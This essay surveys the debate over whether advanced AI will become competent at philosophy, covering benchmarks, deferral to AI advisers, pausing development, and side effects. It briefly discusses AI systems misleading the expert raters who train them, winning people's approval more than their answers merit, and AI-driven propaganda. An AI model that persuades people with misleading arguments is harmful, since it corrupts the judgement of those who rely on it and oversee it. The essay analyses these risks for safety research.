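The benchmark results slightly support the view that capable AI becomes philosophically competent by default, since models have mostly become better at judging arguments as their general abilities have grown. But at least one developer has taken an interest in this skill, since Anthropic helped build the Conceptual Reasoning Index, so some of the improvement may not have come by default. Agreement with a few careful raters about short critiques is also weak evidence of competence on the questions where an error would do the most harm.

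### Whether people would notice

The reader who asked Dai what would go wrong also doubted that people would hand power to AI systems they knew were bad at philosophy, since nobody would employ an AI system as a mathematician if it couldn't do mathematics. The reader thought incompetence should be easier to notice than deception, because an incompetent system isn't necessarily trying to hide anything.

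Two of the dangers Dai describes could arise without anyone handing over power. People could misuse new technology because their own philosophy hadn't kept up with it, and they could fall for persuasive arguments while remaining formally in charge.

Dai answered more directly in the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*. AI systems were then so bad at philosophy that almost nobody trusted them with it. If they appeared to improve more than they really had, many more people would trust them, and those people could be hard to dissuade.

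This is more convincing than it was in 2024, because some people now trust AI with serious philosophical work. For example, AI did most of the writing for Goldstein's journal article. Their trust may be justified, since the models have also improved. But in Wen and colleagues' experiments, people's approval of a model's answers rose much more than the quality of the answers.

A reader of the essay on hands suggested a worse possibility, that the generated landscapes were just as bad as the hands and people didn't notice because they look at hands much more critically. Dai doubted this, because an artist who could paint such landscapes would at least get the number of fingers right. But errors in philosophy could easily go unnoticed, like a rock in a landscape casting its shadow in slightly the wrong direction.

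The reader who had raised the question of trust accepted that philosophy might be hard to evaluate, but saw this as part of a general problem, since an AI system could also recommend economic policies that look good but are bad. Dai thinks the important difference is that people can probably recover from a bad economic policy. The two subjects differ only partly in this respect, because some philosophical errors are recoverable and an economic system could become permanent. However, a recession gives people a reason to question the policy that caused it, while they may never get such a signal that they are wrong about which beings can suffer.

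People might also hand over power in small steps, without ever deciding that AI is good at philosophy. Adelstein expects strong incentives to do so, and compares it to a chief executive giving way to a successor with greater technical skill but somewhat different values. Before people hand over most decisions, he wants AI systems to pass several tests, including being judged better at philosophy than the best humans by professional philosophers, and making good decisions where less is at stake, such as in running a company. Success in running a company wouldn't rule out philosophical errors, because an AI system could make large profits for years while wrongly believing that the digital workers it creates can't suffer.

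## Whether the work can wait and whether it can succeed

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai describes four people he knew who worried about philosophical errors but decided to work on something else. He doesn't name them, and his accounts come mostly from private conversations.

Person A expected the first artificial general intelligence to gain a large lead over its rivals. Person A thought that if it was aligned, it could soon find a way to upload people (run their minds on computers) and leave the philosophical questions to the uploads. Person B thought it wouldn't be very hard to make AI philosophically competent and had an idea for doing so, but was too busy to publish it. Person C kept metaphilosophy in mind while mostly working on other parts of AI safety. Person D considered the problem important and too neglected, but was better suited to intent alignment.

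Person A's plan fails if several companies stay close together, or if uploading takes much longer than expected. Nobody can assess Person B's idea until B explains it, and one reader asked to see even rough notes. Person D's reason makes sense for one researcher, but if everyone who is better at something else follows it, hardly anyone will do the work. A reader of *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* added that money and social rewards draw promising people towards experiments on intent alignment. Working on metaphilosophy instead takes financial security and some disregard for status.

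### Leaving the philosophy to later AI

Person A would defer to uploaded people. A philosopher who now works full time on AI safety told Dai that people could instead defer to AI assistants that accept correction and don't want to act on philosophical views of their own. When asked a question, an assistant would list every possible answer, the serious objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. Human philosophers can spend their whole lives on a small part of such a list, and their successors can't fully trust the result because people make mistakes.

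Dai replied that the map grows exponentially. If every argument has five replies worth considering, a map that starts with one argument has 488,281 entries after eight rounds, and reading one a minute would take about four years of full-time work. The assistant would have to choose which parts to explore, and choosing well takes philosophical judgement. Even a complete map might not settle the question, because philosophers who have read the same literature reach different conclusions. If AI were also speeding up technology and raising urgent new questions, many people would be tempted to let it draw the conclusions as well as map the arguments.

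Bentham's Bulldog gives another reason for deferring. A world with superintelligence could devote an enormous amount of intellectual labour to making AI good at philosophy, so it might find a method that nobody can think of today. He accepts that there may be no such method, or that finding one may require AI that can already answer uncheckable questions.

Deferral also assumes that people won't make irreversible mistakes before good advisers arrive, but companies and governments will be taking advice from earlier systems in the meantime. Suppose a company asks its current model whether the next one is safe enough to release. The model can read the test results, but it also has to judge how much they show about untested situations and how much risk the company may impose on other people. If it reasons badly about either, the company may make an irreversible mistake before a better adviser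 exists. Dai's list of neglected risks in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* includes AI's need for philosophical competence to help with safety research at all.

Connor Leahy, who had called metaphilosophy hopelessly broad, also thought it less urgent than regulating AI and making it safe, since people first have to avoid extinction. But he described a possible future that counts against waiting. In the years before superintelligence, people use weaker AI systems for propaganda so intensively that almost everyone becomes "functionally insane". A later, aligned system could not undo the damage and would not try to. The people who were supposed to guide that system would have lost their judgement before they could ask it anything.

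Leahy had also suggested that there might be no right way to do philosophy. A reader replied that this would make it more important to act early. A smarter system might discover the right method if there is one, but if there isn't, people have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they hand questions over to systems smarter than they are. Leahy thought this was reasonable, but he still wanted to buy time first.

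### Whether anyone knows how to make progress

Even urgent work is a poor use of effort if it can't succeed. Dai wrote in 2023 that he was not making much progress on metaphilosophy by himself. A reader replied that researchers attract people to a new field by showing that its problems are tractable, and that Dai had published few results that could show this. Researchers have since produced expert-rated arguments and moral reasoning tests, which partly answer this complaint by giving newcomers something definite to improve, although they don't explain what good philosophy is.

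Leahy, who thinks philosophy needs regular feedback from reality, proposed a demanding test of success. Someone who had solved metaphilosophy should be able to do extraordinary things, such as inventing new forms of science very quickly or building organisations that last for generations. Such achievements would be easy to observe, but an organisation can last for centuries while holding terrible moral views, so passing the test wouldn't show that someone was right about ethics.

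Another participant made a milder claim, that people learn rules of thumb where they get feedback and then apply them to philosophy, making larger errors the further they get from where they learned them. One of the participant's examples was the Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. They should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If they buy both, they spend $1.20 and get back only $1. Philosophers use such cases to argue that rational beliefs must follow the rules of probability.

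Dai doubted that such general rules could explain detailed philosophical reasoning, and they didn't match his experience working on decision theory. But the example shows that people can borrow a method from a subject with feedback and use it to find mistakes in one without it. The consistency tests for language models take much the same approach.

The philosopher who favoured AI assistants considered working on the problems Dai lists but decided against it, partly because they were so hard to solve. In population ethics and decision theory, there are proofs that every possible answer has some unattractive implication, and philosophers disagree about which implication to accept. Derek Parfit spent decades on his book *On What Matters*, trying to settle the main questions of ethics, but convinced few of his colleagues. The philosopher thought Parfit convinced so few largely because people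 start from different basic intuitions. If so, much more work, by people or AI, might still not produce agreement.

Philosophers don't agree on what good philosophy is. A reader of Dai's essay on hands imagined asking two AI systems how to know whether something is true. One answers in the style of the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, by reflecting on the instability of language. The other recommends evidence and logical reasoning. Many English-speaking philosophers would call the first answer bad philosophy. But the reader had heard a follower of phenomenology, a tradition that studies how things appear in experience, say that answers like the second weren't philosophy at all. A developer who collects examples of excellent philosophy has to take a side in this dispute before training begins.

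One reader thought Dai overestimated the difficulty by confusing uncertainty with indecision. Someone who is uncertain how many planets orbit a distant star can hope to find out, but someone who can't decide whether to use the concept of an objective moral reason in philosophy or avoid it as hopelessly obscure may just have to choose. On this view there is less to discover than Dai thinks. Still, if developers built one choice into powerful AI systems, it would matter a great deal to everyone who would have chosen differently.

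Success might also require less than a complete theory. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?* (2026), Dai and Fin Moorhouse discussed whether a good future needs philosophers to agree, or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. In another discussion, a critic of Dai thought that philosophy and politics together could probably secure 80–90% of the future's value much more easily than all of it. The critic relied partly on moral trade, in which people with different values each give up something that matters less to them. For example, someone who cares most about animals might support a neighbour's plan to restore old cathedrals if the neighbour agrees to a ban on factory farming. Both get more of what they value without having to persuade each other.

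The critic didn't oppose all work on metaphilosophy, but wanted a much narrower goal than solving every problem. Another participant replied that narrowing the scope too early would lead back to the existing strategies, and asked whether even one full-time researcher would be too many. A project with a small chance of success can still deserve a few people when hardly anyone is working on it.

### Slowing AI down or improving it selectively

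Some problems would remain even if developers solved alignment, including the welfare of AI systems, the treatment of animals and the risk of serious moral error. Michael Dickens thinks ordinary research won't solve these problems if AI transforms the world within ten years. Some resemble philosophical problems that have seen little progress in 300 years. Failure on any one of them could be catastrophic, and most research addresses only one.

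Suppose there are five such problems, and each has a 30% chance of being solved in time, whatever happens with the others. The chance of solving all five is

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.2%

This makes it hopeless to work on the problems one at a time, but an ability that helped with all of them would improve the odds. If philosophically competent AI raised the chance of solving each problem to 80%, the chance of solving all five would be about 33%. Dickens's argument is therefore weaker against work on philosophical competence than against separate research on each problem.

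Dickens also considers this option but has several doubts. Nobody knows how to judge philosophical output well enough to train on it. He knew of no one working full time on steering a superintelligence towards solving such problems, and AI companies would have to adopt whatever method researchers found. Even a system that discovered the right answers might not act on them. According to Dickens, nearly all moral philosophers agree that factory farming is wrong, yet it continues.

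He also considers using human-level AI to solve the problems before anyone builds superintelligence. He expects AI to be worse at philosophy than at AI research, so AI systems might rapidly improve their successors before anyone had finished the philosophy. He concludes that the best response is probably to pause the development of the most advanced AI, though he doubts people can arrange one and isn't sure it would help. Most people don't care much about the welfare of AI systems or wild animals, so they might not use the extra time to think about it.

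Dai also concludes that, because philosophy is difficult, people should slow AI down, probably for decades. Dai worries that a movement to solve these philosophical problems could hinder a slowdown unless its members say from the start that the problems may be impossible to solve in time. Their jobs and status would depend on having promising solutions, so they might overrate those solutions, and politicians who heard that experts were making progress would see less need for a pause.

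Some of Dai's readers answered that no achievable pause would be long enough. One pointed out that people have been trying to solve some of these problems for centuries, so a few more decades might not be enough. Elsewhere, Dai has argued that humans seem to have made philosophical progress over the long run, and that they are better at philosophy, relative to their technical ability, than current AI is. These are good reasons to give people more time to think before they rely on AI, but they don't establish how much time would be enough.

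The philosopher who favoured AI assistants agreed that the difficulty of the problems could be a reason to slow down, if solving them before powerful AI arrived would make the future much better. But the philosopher was more optimistic than Dai about waiting for AI's help, and so saw less need for a pause.

Cooper and colleagues want to make that help arrive sooner. Once models can do expert-level work on reducing the risks of AI, they may produce far more of it than people working without AI. A lot then depends on how early this happens compared with the arrival of dangerous abilities. If better conceptual reasoning brings the useful work forward by *a* months and the dangerous abilities forward by *b* months, the extra time for AI-assisted safety work is

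*a* − *b*

Suppose 100 people work on these risks, and AI could do as much work as 10,000 people. Each extra month of AI work would equal more than eight years of work by the human researchers. If *a* is 6 and *b* is 4, people gain two such months. This assumes that the AI's work is as good as the human researchers'. Ten thousand researchers who all accept the same bad argument would be worse than none, because their agreement would make the question look settled.

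In October 2026, Cooper, Oesterheld and others argued on Redwood Research's blog for accelerating conceptual reasoning. The following month, another post there discussed OpenAI's disclosure that its model Astra consistently did worse on safety and alignment tasks than on tasks that advance AI's capabilities. Gaps like this make Dickens doubt that human-level AI would help in time. He favours a pause, while Cooper's team is trying to close the gap.

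The two responses are compatible, since a pause would give researchers longer to improve models' reasoning, and better AI advisers might help people arrange a pause. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* notes that Dai also wants AI to be good at a particular task, arranging a pause, whereas other researchers want it to solve alignment. Both hope to speed up an ability that helps safety more than it adds to the danger.

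### Whether philosophy needs its own research

Developers already want better ways to train AI on tasks that are hard to evaluate, such as giving economic advice or assessing a long research plan. The reader who compared bad philosophy with bad economic policy thought working on this general problem would be more productive. If developers could reliably reward honest and competent work, they could use the same method for philosophy.

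Another reader argued that intent alignment already covers the problem. If a user tells an AI system to do what is ethically best and it does whatever sounds best to the user, it hasn't done what the user intended, so it isn't aligned. An aligned system that was bad at philosophy would try hard to improve, because it would need to find out what the user meant by "ethically best", and it would avoid closing off options in the meantime. The reader thought a system capable of groundbreaking science could surely work this out for itself.

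This would be enough for a system that rated its own philosophical reasoning as weak. It is less reassuring if the system has high confidence in a bad argument, since it would then treat keeping its options open as unnecessary. Waiting might also do harm. For example, a hospital can't put off every decision about who gets an organ until someone has settled the theory of fair distribution.

Another participant in the same discussion argued for treating philosophy separately. People now understand that a powerful mind could have almost any final goals, so developers have to give it the ones they want. The same might be true of its starting beliefs and its way of making decisions. Two equally intelligent systems could then do philosophy differently, and neither could point to a mistake in the other's reasoning. Better training on hard-to-evaluate tasks would make both systems more careful, but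 developers still wouldn't know which to build. Carlsmith's worry about human-like philosophy is similar.

The problem is therefore only partly separate from the general problem of hard-to-evaluate tasks. Research on such tasks should help models notice a false premise, resist flattery and admit uncertainty, and researchers can test this on questions whose answers they know. Work on the general problem alone may still leave out the choice between ways of reasoning. One reader thought a broad definition of intent alignment could include this choice, but suspected that people might then use the broad definition to justify research that only deals with the narrow one.

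### Side effects

Good conceptual reasoning is useful to anyone who has to act on limited evidence, including people trying to build more powerful AI. A model that gets better at choosing between untested research ideas will help with both safety and capabilities. Cooper's team believes that conceptual research is more useful for safety than for capabilities, relative to other kinds of research. This is plausible, because a researcher trying to make a model better at programming can measure the result, whereas many safety questions depend on argument alone. But nobody has measured the difference.

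*Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)* offers the first version of the team's dataset to "mission-aligned projects", and people still have to request access to the ratings. This gives the team some control over who uses its work. It probably wouldn't hold back a large AI company for long, because a company that saw the method succeed could hire experts to rate arguments of its own.

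Persuasion is a more direct danger, since a model trained to write arguments that experts rate highly may learn to mislead the experts. Training models only to judge arguments seems safer, but a developer could use the judge's scores as the reward for training a writer. The judge could also warn people about misleading arguments. Whether it does more harm than good may depend on whether people who want to persuade use it better than people who want protection.

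Better reasoning might also make a badly aligned system more dangerous, which is williawa's objection to the plans of Cooper's team. Dai sees a similar trade-off in strategic competence, the ability to plan well in complicated situations. He thinks improving it could be extremely important but is more double-edged than improving philosophical competence. A reader suggested building tools that help groups of people plan, instead of making AI systems themselves better strategists. In philosophy, the same approach would favour tools that find objections over systems that decide what to believe.

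Theoretical work on metaphilosophy has fewer of these risks. Dai wrote that he chose it partly because it seemed the least likely to cause harm of the AI-related topics he could work on. But research that never affects how anyone trains AI won't do much good unless it persuades people to slow down.

Progress could also bring forward the release of dangerous systems. In *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are unlikely to allow the release of a system with an obvious unsolved problem. Solving that problem speeds up the release, while problems they don't understand remain unsolved. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may do little good or even cause harm. For example, if Person D solves intent alignment quickly, there may be less time for philosophy.

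Philosophical competence is still mostly illegible in this sense. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai sees some hope in making the neglected problems clear to future AI advisers, if not to today's leaders, but he recognises that this too depends on whether the advisers are good at philosophy. Benchmarks might help leaders understand the problem sooner, and a low score could lead a company to wait. But a high score could lead it to go ahead with asking its model how to treat digital minds, even if the test covered only short critiques.

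### How the rankings come apart

Small differences on each of these questions can lead to a large difference in how people rank the work. Suppose Ruth and Martin each estimate four probabilities. They estimate each one assuming that the statements above it in the table are true, so they can multiply the four together. The numbers are invented.

| Judgement | Ruth | Martin | Ruth's figure divided by Martin's |
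|---|---|---|---|
| Irrecoverable stakes: bad philosophy by AI would lead to a permanent catastrophe | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 |
| No competence by default: capable AI will be bad at philosophy unless people make a special effort | 0.65 | 0.2 | 3.25 |
| Cannot wait: the damage will happen before later AI can fix the problem | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Work succeeds: a research programme started now would prevent the catastrophe | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 |
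| All four | 0.004875 | 0.00001 | about 490 |

Ruth thinks the programme has about a 1 in 200 chance of preventing a catastrophe, while Martin thinks the chance is 1 in 100,000. They never differ by more than a factor of six on any single question, and both think the programme will probably fail. If another safety project costs the same and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, Ruth should prefer the philosophy programme because she thinks it is nearly five times as likely to prevent one, while Martin should prefer the other project by a factor of 100.

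Side effects could make Ruth and Martin disagree more. If both think the programme also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, for example by making AI more persuasive, Ruth should still support it, but Martin should want nobody to run it, because he thinks it is 100 times as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one.

Evidence could probably change the last judgement, the chance that the work succeeds, more than the others. How bad an error would be depends partly on disputed moral questions, and people may learn too late whether the work could have waited. Researchers can test whether competence comes by default. A clear success could sharply lower Ruth's figure of 0.65, but a failure could raise it to at most 1, which would increase her total by about half. The chance that the work succeeds starts much lower, so it has more room to rise, and researchers have hardly begun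 to test it.

For example, suppose researchers trained a model on expert ratings, and philosophers from several other traditions found its judgement on new topics much better than an untrained copy's. Martin might then raise his last figure from 0.01 to 0.05. His total would be five times as high, but Ruth's would still be almost 100 times his because they disagree about the other three questions.
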